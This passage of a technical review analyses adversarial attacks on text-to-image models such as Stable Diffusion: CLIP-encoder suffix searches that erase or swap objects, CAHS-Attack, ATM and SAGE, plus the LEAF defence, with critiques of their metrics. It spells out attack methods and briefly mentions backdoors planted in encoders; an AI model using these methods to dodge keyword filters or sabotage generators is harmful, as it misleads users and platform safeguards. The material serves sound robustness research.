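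$$d_i = \tau(s_i) - \tau(s_i')$$

The scenes vary and the object stays the same, so a dimension that moves in the same direction every time probably has something to do with the object. The attack puts this to a vote. For dimension $j$, the mask $I_j$ is 1 if

$$\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(d_{i,j})\Bigr| > \epsilon n$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold below 1. Zhuang and colleagues call the selected dimensions "steerable key dimensions". The attack then minimises the similarity on those dimensions only:

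$$\min_{x'}\; \cos\bigl(\tau(x)\odot I,\; \tau(x')\odot I\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, which sets every dimension outside the mask to zero.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose embeddings have four dimensions and the attacker uses three sentence pairs. If the first sentence has the embedding (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, −0.3) with the young man and (0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3) without him, then $d_1$ is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6). The other two pairs give $d_2$ and $d_3$ in the same way.

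| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| $d_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| $d_3$ | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Sum of signs | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Mask $I$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $\epsilon = 0.9$ the threshold is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so only the first and fourth dimensions pass. Now suppose the clean prompt "A snake and a young man" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, −0.4) and the search is comparing two suffixes.

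| Suffix | Embedding of the changed prompt | Cosine on all dimensions | Cosine on masked dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.4) | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| B | (0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.55 | −0.14 |

The untargeted attack would choose A, which changes the embedding more overall. But A barely changes the two dimensions linked to the young man, so he would probably stay in the picture while the snake or the setting changed. The targeted attack would choose B, which reverses the fourth dimension, nearly cancels the first, and happens to leave the other two close to their original values.

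The experiment used $n = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$. A sum of ten signs, each plus or minus one, exceeds 9 only when all ten agree, so the "majority vote" had to be unanimous. This is a sensible precaution, because if each sign were random and equally likely to be plus or minus, a dimension would pass with a probability of only 1 in 512. But the vote ignores the size of each difference, so a tiny but consistent shift counts as much as a large one.

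The genetic search lowered the object's score from 0.229 to 0.186, and PGD did almost as well. In the published examples, a bicycle disappears while the brick wall remains, and a plate disappears from under an apple. These examples are the only evidence that the rest of the picture is preserved, because the scores measure only the erased object. The formula neither rewards nor penalizes changes to the unmasked dimensions, so it doesn't ensure that the rest stays the same. Zhuang and colleagues also did not report how far the untargeted attack lowers the same object's score, so their numbers don't show how much the mask contributes.

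### Replacing one object or style with another

Replacing an object is harder than removing one because the picture has to show a specific new object. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports suffixes that swap one object for another in Stable Diffusion and that were found through CLIP's text encoder. Success depended strongly on the direction of the swap, so a suffix search might often turn one object into a second but seldom do the reverse. An average success rate therefore depends heavily on which pairs a study includes.

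Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method starts with the target. They generate ten pictures from a plain prompt such as "a photo of a pizza" and convert them to embeddings with CLIP's image encoder. The search then looks for an adversarial prompt whose text embedding is close to those of the ten pictures:

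$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\bigl(1-\cos(f_u, f_{x'})\bigr)$$

Here $f_u$ is the embedding of reference picture $u$, $U$ is the number of reference pictures, and $f_{x'}$ is the embedding of the adversarial prompt. The generator runs once to produce the reference pictures and is not used in the search.

Gradients alone produce a vector that may not correspond to any token, so the method keeps an adjustable vector for each position and, at every step, finds the real token whose embedding is nearest. The encoder processes the real tokens, and the resulting gradient updates the adjustable vectors. The search excludes non-English tokens and tokens related to the ten words nearest to the target in a separate language model.

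The attacker may add five tokens or replace every word except the nouns. Zhang, Wang and Liu applied both versions to 100 prompts with ten target objects, including a toucan, a tractor and a zombie, and generated ten images for each prompt-target pair.

| Change to the prompt | Pictures that showed the target | Pairs with at least one success in ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.3% |
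| Five added tokens | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| All words except nouns replaced | 25.7% | 44.8% |

RIATIG, an earlier targeted attack that uses a genetic search, succeeded on at most 1.3 per cent of pictures under the same rules. Comparing the two columns also shows that the attack works unevenly. If every picture had an independent 25.7 per cent chance of success, about 95 per cent of the pairs would succeed at least once in ten tries, but only 44.8 per cent did. More than half of the pairs never worked, so some adversarial prompts must work most of the time.

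Changing only the style, to animation, oil painting, sketch or watercolour, was harder. To protect the original object, Zhang, Wang and Liu used a mask much like the one for erasing objects. They swapped the object in the clean prompt for a series of others, marked the dimensions that were consistently higher for the original, and penalised changes to them. With five added tokens, 10.5 per cent of the pictures had the target style, against 3.7 per cent for clean prompts, and 87.8 per cent still showed the object. Without the penalty, 39.3 per cent had the target style, but only 71.4 per cent still showed the object. The encoder evidently represents style and subject in partly overlapping dimensions.

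Many of the successful replacements may not have been errors by the model. The added tokens included "pollo", Spanish for chicken, when the target was a cock, "deere", as in John Deere, when it was a tractor, and "pizz" when it was a pizza. "Spitfire" produced a warplane. A human reader who saw "pollo" at the end of a prompt might well expect a chicken. Zhang, Wang and Liu's analysis supports this reading. Among prompts that CLIP's text encoder classified under the target, 66.9 per cent produced the target at least once in ten pictures, compared with 21.8 per cent of all adversarial prompts. Many of the successes thus show that the encoder can link indirect hints to the target, which is a problem for a keyword filter but not a malfunction of the generator.

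The evaluation also used CLIP, to classify whether each picture showed the target. Because the search had optimised the prompts for similarity in a CLIP model, human ratings or an unrelated classifier would have been more convincing.

Zhang, Wang and Liu describe weaknesses in the choice of words and the denoiser as well as in the CLIP encoder. For successful prompts with one added token, they examined the attention map from the first part of the first denoising step and could already recognise the final object in 83.6 per cent of cases. The embeddings therefore appear to determine the image's subject almost immediately. But the analysis covered only successful prompts, so the figure does not show how often a similar map precedes a failure.

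### A tree search over characters

Xia and colleagues use the same objective, encoder and version of Stable Diffusion as Zhuang and colleagues, but they search harder and allow more edits. They call CAHS-Attack a black-box method. It needs no gradients, but it needs CLIP's text encoder to score each candidate.

The first stage replaces three characters inside the prompt. A genetic search mutates these replacements, either by trying a new character in the same place or by restoring one original character and changing another elsewhere, so the number of edits stays at three. The best candidates go to the second stage, a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds three characters at the end. Each branch of the tree adds one character. The search follows the branch with the lowest average similarity so far, extends it, completes the suffix with random characters, and uses the resulting similarity to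 update the averages along the branch. Unlike an ordinary tree search, which keeps only the averages, it also stores the best complete suffix found, so a rare good result isn't lost.

Xia and colleagues tested the attack on one short and one long prompt for each of 1,000 object classes and generated 50 images per class. Every short prompt was "A photo of [class]", and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. The table shows their main results and their results for parts of the method.

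| Change to the prompt | FID, short | CLIP score, short | FID, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 0.279 | 18.0 | 0.318 |
| Three characters added by tree search | 26.7 | 0.259 | 16.0 | 0.323 |
| Three characters replaced | 65.6 | 0.163 | 29.9 | 0.256 |
| Three replaced, and a fixed suffix such as "###" | 110.8 | 0.160 | 74.4 | 0.257 |
| Full CAHS-Attack | 118.9 | 0.149 | 79.3 | 0.253 |

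The full attack is much stronger than the five-character one, but the tree search accounts for little of the difference. Replacing three characters inside the prompt causes nearly all of the drop in CLIP score. On long prompts, the score is 0.256 after this step and 0.253 after the whole procedure. The suffix has a larger effect on FID, but a fixed "###" produces most of that effect.

Replacing characters can also change what the prompt means. In "A photo of a tench", only "tench" identifies the subject, and changing three of its five letters could leave a word that no human reader would recognise either. A picture of something else is then a reasonable response. Xia and colleagues limit the number of edits but not the change in meaning. The high FID values probably reflect pictures of the wrong subjects at least as much as poor image quality, because a set of sharp pictures with different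 contents also lies far from the reference set.

From these results, Xia and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion's weakness stems fundamentally from its fragile CLIP text encoder, and Zhuang and colleagues make much the same claim. The experiments show that access to the encoder is enough to mount an attack. They cannot show that the encoder is the only weak part, because they searched only for prompts that disturb the encoder and never paired the same generator with a different one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) gives evidence that the denoising process is also at fault. A better test would be to repair the encoder, leave the generator unchanged, and measure how much of the damage disappears.

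### Retraining the encoder

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, made such a repair with a method called LEAF, short for Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning. Struppek and colleagues had retrained CLIP to ignore a fixed list of look-alike letters. LEAF has no list and instead searches for a damaging change to each training sentence. It minimises

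$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{S_i'}\;\bigl\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i')\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder, $f_\theta$ is the one being trained, $S_i$ is a clean sentence, and $S_i'$ is an altered version within a set Levenshtein distance of it. That distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The inner maximum finds the worst permitted change. The outer minimum trains the new encoder to give the altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. As with Struppek and colleagues' fix, the image generator needs no retraining.

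Finding the worst change for every sentence would take too long, so LEAF approximates it in two steps. It picks 50 random positions, tries a space in each, and keeps the position where the space moves the embedding most. Then it tries 50 random characters in that position and keeps the most damaging one. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a stronger attack the same group developed earlier. Training made 30 passes through 80,000 captions, with one character changed per caption.

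Abad Rocamora and colleagues also excluded changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, the attack turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and the generator correctly drew the new word. Training on such pairs would train the encoder to treat "bear" and "beer" as the same. The rule depends on a dictionary and misses some words, such as "grads" for "grass". Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues describe a comparable check.

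To test the result, they used Charmer to minimise the same cosine similarity as in the query-free attack. They reran the search for each encoder, so the repaired one was tested on prompts optimised against it. A different CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scored how well the pictures matched the clean captions. The table gives the mean scores, multiplied by 100, on captions from the MS-COCO photo collection.

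| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF reduces the damage, but most of it remains. With two changed characters, Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses 8.5 points with its original encoder, and LEAF recovers 2.3 of them, about a quarter. For SDXL, it recovers about a third of the loss. With one changed character, LEAF improves Stable Diffusion 1.5's score only slightly on MS-COCO, and on a second collection, Flickr30k, it scores slightly lower than the original encoder (30.37 against 30.72).

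The embeddings improved far more than the pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one changed character, the cosine similarity between the clean and altered captions rose from 0.56 to 0.87, but the picture score rose by less than half a point. Embedding similarity, which all these attacks minimise, is therefore only a rough guide to the effect on the picture. One possible reason is that LEAF trains the single vector that CLIP assigns to a whole sentence, while Stable Diffusion reads a separate vector for each position. Another is that the denoiser reacts strongly even to small changes in its input. Replacing the encoder still reduced the damage with the generator unchanged, so the encoder is responsible for at least part of it.

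The new text encoders cause a modest loss of performance on ordinary inputs. The score for clean captions fell by 0.5 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 0.1 on SDXL. CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs fell from 76.4 to 73.4 per cent with the new text encoder for ViT-L/14, and by 0.2 and 1.5 points for two larger models. The rule against new words limits this loss. In a related test that also used a retrained image encoder, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent with the rule and to 65.5 per cent without it.

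LEAF's image-generation tests cover at most four changed characters, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole tokens. Adding a five-character word or making six edits, as CAHS-Attack does, exceeds that limit. The protection might extend to these attacks, since the gains persist up to four characters after training on only one, but these results don't establish that.

### Models with other text encoders

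All the attacks so far depend on CLIP, which many newer generators combine with other encoders or no longer use. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), Stable Diffusion 3 uses three encoders and HiDream-I1 uses four, and recent additions include the large language model Llama 3.1.

A second text encoder adds little protection if it is also a CLIP model and the attacker targets both. SDXL has two CLIP encoders, and changing two characters lowered its score by 7.3 points in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test, compared with 8.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

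Encoders of different kinds might be harder to mislead at once, because an adversarial prompt tuned to one would be processed differently by the others, which might still supply the clean meaning. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is indirect because they planted backdoors in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, which changes the weights and not the prompt. They found that the smallest set of encoders an attacker must alter depends on the aim, such as replacing an object or the whole scene.

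Language models seem steadier as text encoders, but they are not immune to changes in wording. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested this in image search, with 190 queries over about a million video frames. They made small edits to each query and measured how much the ranking of results changed. Even adding a full stop at the end could change the ranking. A model with a text encoder based on Llama 3 and another trained to resist character changes gave the most stable rankings under small edits of this kind, but the Llama-based model did consistently poorly when the edit reduced a query to its keywords. Search rankings are also only an indirect measure of the effect on image generation, since a shift in the encoder's output that reorders similar frames might not noticeably change a generated image.

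*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that ordinary changes to image descriptions caused only slight instability in recent models, including FLUX-1.1-Pro. This is little evidence that the models would resist deliberate attacks, because random characters also had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The damage appeared only when Zhuang and colleagues searched for characters that would cause it.

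There is little evidence that optimised suffixes transfer to a very different system. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) shows two suffixes, found with Stable Diffusion 1.4, that also worked on DALL-E 3. One turned a person into a bird, and the other turned a knife into a dog. This is surprising because DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts before generating images. But these are two chosen successes, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed. The early reports of made-up words have the same weakness.

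None of these studies ran the query-free search against T5 or a Qwen encoder and then generated images from the resulting prompts. The method allows it, because the attacker needs a copy of the generator's text encoder, and the developers of open models such as Qwen-Image publish theirs. A fair test would have to rerun the search on the new encoder.

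## Experiments that use gradients through the image generator

The encoder-only attacks don't use pictures during the search, and the LEAF results suggest that embedding similarity only loosely predicts what the picture will show. An attacker who has the generator's weights can measure the damage directly by generating a picture and running an image classifier on it. They then work backwards from the classifier's score through the decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the words of the prompt. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which to shift each word to make the object harder to recognise. The search takes a lot of computation because every step has to generate a picture.

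### How Auto-attack chooses its words

*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this kind called Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models, or ATM. It starts from a clean prompt such as "A photo of a silver salmon", keeps the words "silver salmon", and replaces or adds other words until Stable Diffusion no longer draws a recognisable salmon.

Gradients describe small shifts, but there is no such thing as a small shift from one word to another. ATM gets around this by learning a score for every vocabulary word at every position it may change. These scores form a matrix $\omega$, with one row per position $k$ and one column per word $i$. To pick a word, ATM adds random noise $g$ to the scores and converts the sums into weights:

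$$w_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\bigl((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/T\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/T\bigr)}$$

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution and can be drawn by computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$ for a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights favour the leading word. The text encoder then receives the weighted average of all the word embeddings, which changes smoothly with $\omega$, so gradients can pass through it. This technique is called Gumbel-Softmax sampling.

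Here is an example with a vocabulary of three words and invented scores.

| | feather | bridge | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score $\omega$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Random number $u$ | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gumbel noise $g$ | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| Weight at $T=1$ | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Weight at $T=0.5$ | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Weight at $T=0.1$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

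If the three words had the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the average at $T=1$ would be (0.33, 0.80), which is not the embedding of any word. At $T=0.1$ it would be almost exactly (0, 1), the embedding of "bridge". "Feather" has the highest learned score, but the noise put "bridge" ahead in this draw. Over many draws, "feather" would be chosen about 51 per cent of the time, "bridge" 31 and "lamp" 19. The search therefore keeps trying words with lower scores, and a finished matrix can produce many different prompts.

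A mask $M$ protects the object's name. It is 0 at the positions of "silver salmon" and 1 elsewhere, and after each draw ATM sets

$$c' \leftarrow (1-M)\odot c + M\odot c'$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt and $c'$ the changed one. Each of the 100 search steps then generates a picture from $c'$ and scores it with a CLIP classifier, which compares the picture with the names of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The margin loss turns these scores into a single number to minimise:

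$$\ell = \max\Bigl(0,\; h_y - \max_{i\neq y} h_i + \kappa\Bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the score of the correct class, and the second term is the score of the best wrong class. Suppose a picture scores 25 for "salmon" and 22 for "feather". Du and colleagues set the margin $\kappa$ to 30, so the loss is 25 − 22 + 30 = 33. If a later picture scores 18 for "salmon" and 27 for "feather", the label has changed, but the loss is still 21 and the search goes on. The scores they plot lie between roughly 12 and 30, so a wrong class could hardly ever lead by 30. The loss therefore keeps pushing the picture away from its class long after the label has changed. (The published objective says to maximise this loss, which would make the salmon easier to recognise, but the algorithm minimises it.)

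Left alone, this search would produce gibberish, so ATM adds two penalties. For fluency, a language model predicts which words are likely to follow the preceding ones, and the penalty grows when $\omega$ favours unlikely words. For similarity, a measure called BERTScore matches each word of the clean prompt with its closest counterpart in the changed one:

$$S = \sum_i a_i \max_j\, v_i^{\top} v'_j$$

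The vectors $v_i$ and $v'_j$ represent the words of the two prompts in context, and the weights $a_i$ are larger for rare words. The full loss is $\ell + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE} + \gamma\,(1-S)$, where CE is the fluency penalty and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two constraints.

After the search, ATM draws 100 prompts from the finished matrix, generates an image for each, and keeps the prompts whose images CLIP misclassifies.

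### The success rates and the random baseline

Du and colleagues attacked a short and a long prompt for each ImageNet class. The short prompts were "A photo of [class]". ChatGPT wrote the long ones, descriptions of up to 77 tokens, and people checked them. The table includes the inception score, which is higher when the pictures in a set are easy to classify and varied.

| Prompts | Change | Success | Text similarity to clean prompt | FID | Inception score |
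|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | – | 1.00 | 18.51 | 101.3 |
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 | 29.21 | 66.7 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 | 30.09 | 66.0 |
| Long | None | – | 1.00 | 17.95 | 103.6 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 | 24.16 | 91.3 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 | 29.65 | 66.1 |

The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the 1,000 classes. Each class had 100 candidate prompts, and an attack appears to count as successful if any one of them works. If each prompt independently had a 5 per cent chance of changing the label, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly succeed. The 91.1 per cent success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a single adversarial prompt works.

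Some classes might count as successes without any attack. CLIP recognised the right class in only 82.0 per cent of the pictures from clean short prompts and 78.8 per cent of those from clean long prompts. In the rest, either the generator or the classifier had failed. The evaluation lacks a baseline that gives the clean prompt the same 100 tries and applies the same rule for success.

On short prompts, random changes succeeded for 79.2 per cent of the classes, so using gradients added only 12 percentage points. Du and colleagues attribute the high success rate of random changes to the fragility of short prompts, which contain few tokens. That may be right, although Zhuang and colleagues' random characters hardly affected the average CLIP score of their pictures. The two results are compatible, because a few failed pictures barely change an average but may be enough for a success under ATM's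 rule. Du and colleagues do not describe how they made the random changes or how many candidates the random baseline had.

On long prompts, the gap between ATM and random changes is 40 points, but the comparison is uneven because the random changes left the text much closer to the clean prompt (a similarity of 0.94, against 0.84 for ATM). With 50 search steps instead of 100, ATM's prompts stayed closer to the originals than the random ones did, with a similarity of 0.97, and still succeeded for 68.7 per cent of the classes. This is the paper's best evidence that gradients help find effective changes that random search misses.

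The constraints reduce the success rate on long prompts by about ten points. Without them, ATM reached 91.3 per cent, but text similarity fell to 0.37. The fluency penalty alone raises similarity to 0.79, compared with 0.51 for BERTScore alone.

Even a similarity of 0.84 does not guarantee that the prompt kept its meaning. In one long prompt, "a large, mounted cannon" became "a large, hand cannon", which is a different weapon. Another began "These duck shark a round body". The mask protected the word "duck", but it is hard to say what a correct picture of that prompt would contain. Short prompts are easier to judge. Most of the published ones add a second object, as in "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather", and a picture without a recognisable salmon fails that prompt.

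To check the classifier, Du and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if none of three classifiers recognised the object, and the success rates hardly changed. Switching to a different sampler, DPM-Solver, lowered success on long prompts from 81.2 to 76.5 per cent. They show pictures from a few prompts transferred to DALL-E 2 and the commercial service Midjourney but don't count the failures, so how often the prompts transfer is unknown.

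### Four ways to lose an object

Du and colleagues identified recurring patterns in the successful prompts. The preprint of *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* lists four. The conference paper lists three in its abstract and main text and puts the fourth, word order, in its appendix. The researchers do not report how many of the successful prompts fit each pattern.

When ATM changed "peak" to "peafowl" at the end of a long description of a mountain, the picture showed a peafowl and no mountain. Du and colleagues attribute this to how fast each object takes shape during denoising. They define speed as the increase, at each step, in the unfinished picture's similarity to the final one, measured with SSIM. In their account, the object that forms faster determines the outline, and the slower one never appears.

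To test whether other words in the description were responsible for the missing mountain, they encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the embeddings. The mountain was still almost completely absent. The text encoder never processed the two nouns together, so it could not have mixed them up, and the mountain must have been lost in the denoiser. This is direct evidence that the encoder does not cause every failure, though it comes from only one pair of objects and joined embeddings are an unusual input.

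The evidence that speed matters is weaker. Across 1,000 pictures of various classes, made from the same starting noise, some resembled their final form much earlier than others, and a second similarity measure gave the same result. This shows that speeds differ, but not that speed decides which object survives. One could test that by measuring the speed of many objects separately, predicting which object in each pair will survive, and then generating the pairs.

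**Similar outlines.** The prompt "A silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather shaped like a salmon. Du and colleagues denoised for eight steps with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to "a photo of a feather". The result looked much like the picture from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a photo of a magician" instead, no magician appeared, because early steps fix the coarse layout and a magician doesn't fit the outline of a fish as a feather does. The same procedure worked in both directions for a weasel and an elephant, a rhino and an armadillo, and a sea lion and a spaniel.

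The paper states as a rule that two objects blend if the distance between their early outlines is below a threshold. It gives no value for the threshold, so the rule cannot yet predict new cases. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues say more cautiously that such objects blend "with a certain probability".

**Words with two meanings.** The prompt "a photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a wooden bat. An attention map confirmed that the word "bat" was linked to the stick-shaped object. People would also take "a bat and a ball" to mean sports equipment, so the second image is arguably correct. The prompt "a warthog and a traitor" produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft. Warthog is the nickname of the A-10, an American attack aircraft, and adding "traitor" may have pushed the model towards that meaning. This is a better example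 of a failure because few people would expect an aircraft from that prompt.

**Word order.** In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" near the end still produced clogs. Position may not be the cause, since changing "a type of footwear" to "a type of pistol" also changes what the sentence defines. Du and colleagues therefore tried the template "A photo of A, B and C" with a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six orders. They concluded that an earlier replacement matters more for some nouns and a later one matters more for others. Almost any result would fit that conclusion, and moving this pattern to the appendix was reasonable.

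### Worse pictures or different subjects

The preprint's abstract says that ATM's prompts remove the object without compromising image quality, but FID rose from 18.51 to 30.09 on short prompts and from 17.95 to 29.65 on long ones. The conference abstract drops the claim, and the appendix says that low-quality images are "also an objective" of the attack. Both the preprint's claim and the appendix's statement go further than the evidence allows, because FID does not distinguish poor images from good images of the wrong thing.

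Du and colleagues computed FID against the ImageNet validation photographs, which cover all 1,000 classes equally, using 50 generated pictures per class. If an attack replaces salmon with flawless photographs of feathers, FID still rises because the generated set has too few salmon and too many feathers.

As a toy example, suppose the feature network produces a single number, 10 for a fish and 0 for a bird, and the reference photographs are half fish and half birds. The mean and standard deviation are then both 5. With one feature, FID reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If an attack turns every fish into a perfect photograph of a bird, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0, and FID is 25 + 25 = 50 although no picture is poor. If the attack also turns every bird into a fish, the mean and standard deviation don't change, so FID is 0 although every prompt has failed.

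The random baseline supports the suspicion that much of the rise in FID comes from changed subjects. On short prompts, random changes alone raised FID to 29.21, an increase 92 per cent as large as ATM's, so most of the increase there did not depend on the gradient search.

The inception score does not settle the matter either. It is $\exp\bigl(H(y) - H(y\mid x)\bigr)$, where the first entropy measures how varied the labels are across the whole set and the second measures how uncertain the classifier is about individual pictures. The score fell from 101.3 to 66.0 on short prompts, which could mean fewer kinds of object, less recognisable objects or both. Reporting the two entropies separately would help distinguish these, but it would not show whether the pictures were technically poor, because a sharp picture of a feather in the shape of a salmon would also confuse the classifier.

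FID and the inception score also contradict each other when the length of the search changes.

| Search steps, long prompts | Success | FID | Inception score | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.7% | 34.00 | 93.9 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 81.2% | 29.65 | 66.1 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 67.2% | 45.23 | 58.5 | 0.82 |

Between 50 and 100 steps, FID improved but the inception score got much worse. Du and colleagues read the lower FID as better image quality, but also write that the images at 50 steps were still good. These numbers are not enough to say firmly whether quality improved or declined.

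A control set would separate the two effects. Researchers would identify what each attacked picture shows, then have the same model draw those subjects from clean prompts in the same proportions. If the attacked pictures still had a higher FID from the reference set than the control pictures, that would be much better evidence of lost quality. Blended objects would need separate treatment because there is no ordinary prompt for them. Human raters could also judge sharpness and realism without seeing the prompt.

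ATM's margin loss rewards a confident wrong label, so a sharp image of a feather satisfies it at least as well as a smeared image of a salmon. Low quality is therefore not really the aim of ATM, despite the remark in the appendix. An attack on quality itself would minimise a score for sharpness or realism while keeping the object recognisable, so a successful attack would produce a recognisable salmon with visible faults.

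### SAGE: searching the noise as well as the words

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a method that searches for failures in the generator's two inputs, the prompt and the noise from which the image begins. On the prompt side, it searches both readable text and token embeddings that need not match any word.

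All three searches start from "A photo of a [class]" and minimise the same quantity,

$$D(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} P_i(I)$$

where $I$ is the generated picture and $P_i(I)$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the named object. For a token embedding $e$ added after the class name, each step is

$$e \leftarrow e - r\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_e D(I)\bigr)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape poor solutions. This works because the denoiser uses the text embeddings at every step, so the gradient has a short path back to them.

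The starting noise enters only once, at the beginning, so its gradient must travel back through the whole denoising process and fades almost to nothing. SAGE builds a shortcut. While searching for a small change $d_z$ to the noise, it also mixes $d_z$ into the latent at an intermediate step:

$$z_t^{*} = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d_z$$

SAGE uses a shortcut that lets the gradient reach $d_z$ directly, then removes it before generating the final picture. Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pairs of pictures made with and without the shortcut, and the top label differed in only 0.02 per cent of pairs.

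The prompt search must produce real words, so a language model, LLaMA, proposes at least 100 candidates for the next word. SAGE optimises a free embedding while keeping it near these candidates, adds the closest candidate to the prompt, and repeats this for up to ten words. It also looks one word further ahead, because some words cause no failure themselves but make the next word much more effective.

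### Whether the generator or the classifier failed

Any search that tries to lower a classifier's score can succeed by fooling the classifier, for example with a normal picture of a cat that it fails to recognise. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by combining several classifiers and an object detector, but in a test with 40 repetitions, human annotators confirmed only 32.5 per cent of the image generator's supposed failures. After the researchers added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects, which cannot rely on texture, the confirmed share rose to 77.5 per cent.

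This casts doubt on ATM's headline numbers, because Du and colleagues optimised against a single CLIP classifier and checked the outcome only with other classifiers. ATM can change only words, so it has less freedom to fool a classifier than if it could change the noise, and its error rate is probably lower than in Liu and colleagues' first setup. But without human ratings, nobody knows how many of the 91.1 per cent are real failures.

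For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used 20 common objects and ran each search 512 times. Three of seven student annotators rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. The table gives success rates based on these ratings.

| Generator | Search over noise | Search over token embeddings | Search over readable prompts | Failed pictures from successful prompts |
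|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.7% | 87.5% | 59.8% | 67.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 74.6% | 84.2% | 52.1% | 60.4% |
| GLIDE | 88.9% | 88.0% | 70.7% | 76.4% |

Liu and colleagues' claim that the generator was at fault in over 80 per cent of the failures refers to the first figure in the table, from the noise search on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The classifiers reported a failure in every one of those searches, and people confirmed 80.7 per cent of them. The claim does not apply to the prompt search, where 59.8 per cent of searches found a prompt that met the human standard. The classifiers missed some real failures there because they cannot judge whether a cat is performing the right action.

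The standard for a successful prompt was also low. At least 10 of its 100 pictures had to be failures, compared with more than 80 for a token embedding. Still, about two-thirds of the pictures from successful prompts were failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A simpler search that tried all of LLaMA's candidates and kept the most damaging word succeeded only 6.4 per cent of the time. SAGE reports how often each prompt produces a failure over many seeds, so its evidence about typical prompts is considerably stronger than ATM's.

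### Readable prompts that fail

The first of SAGE's four failure types consists of ordinary, easily understood sentences for which the generator produces the wrong image. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually produces correct images for "A photo of a cat and fish", but with "fighting" in place of "and", 97 per cent of the pictures contained no cat. The model evidently treated "fighting fish" as the name of a kind of fish. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd did not make this mistake. "A cat chasing dogs" failed in 66 per cent of the pictures, but "playing with dogs" in only 29 per cent, perhaps because a chasing cat has an unusual posture that is hard for the denoiser to generate.

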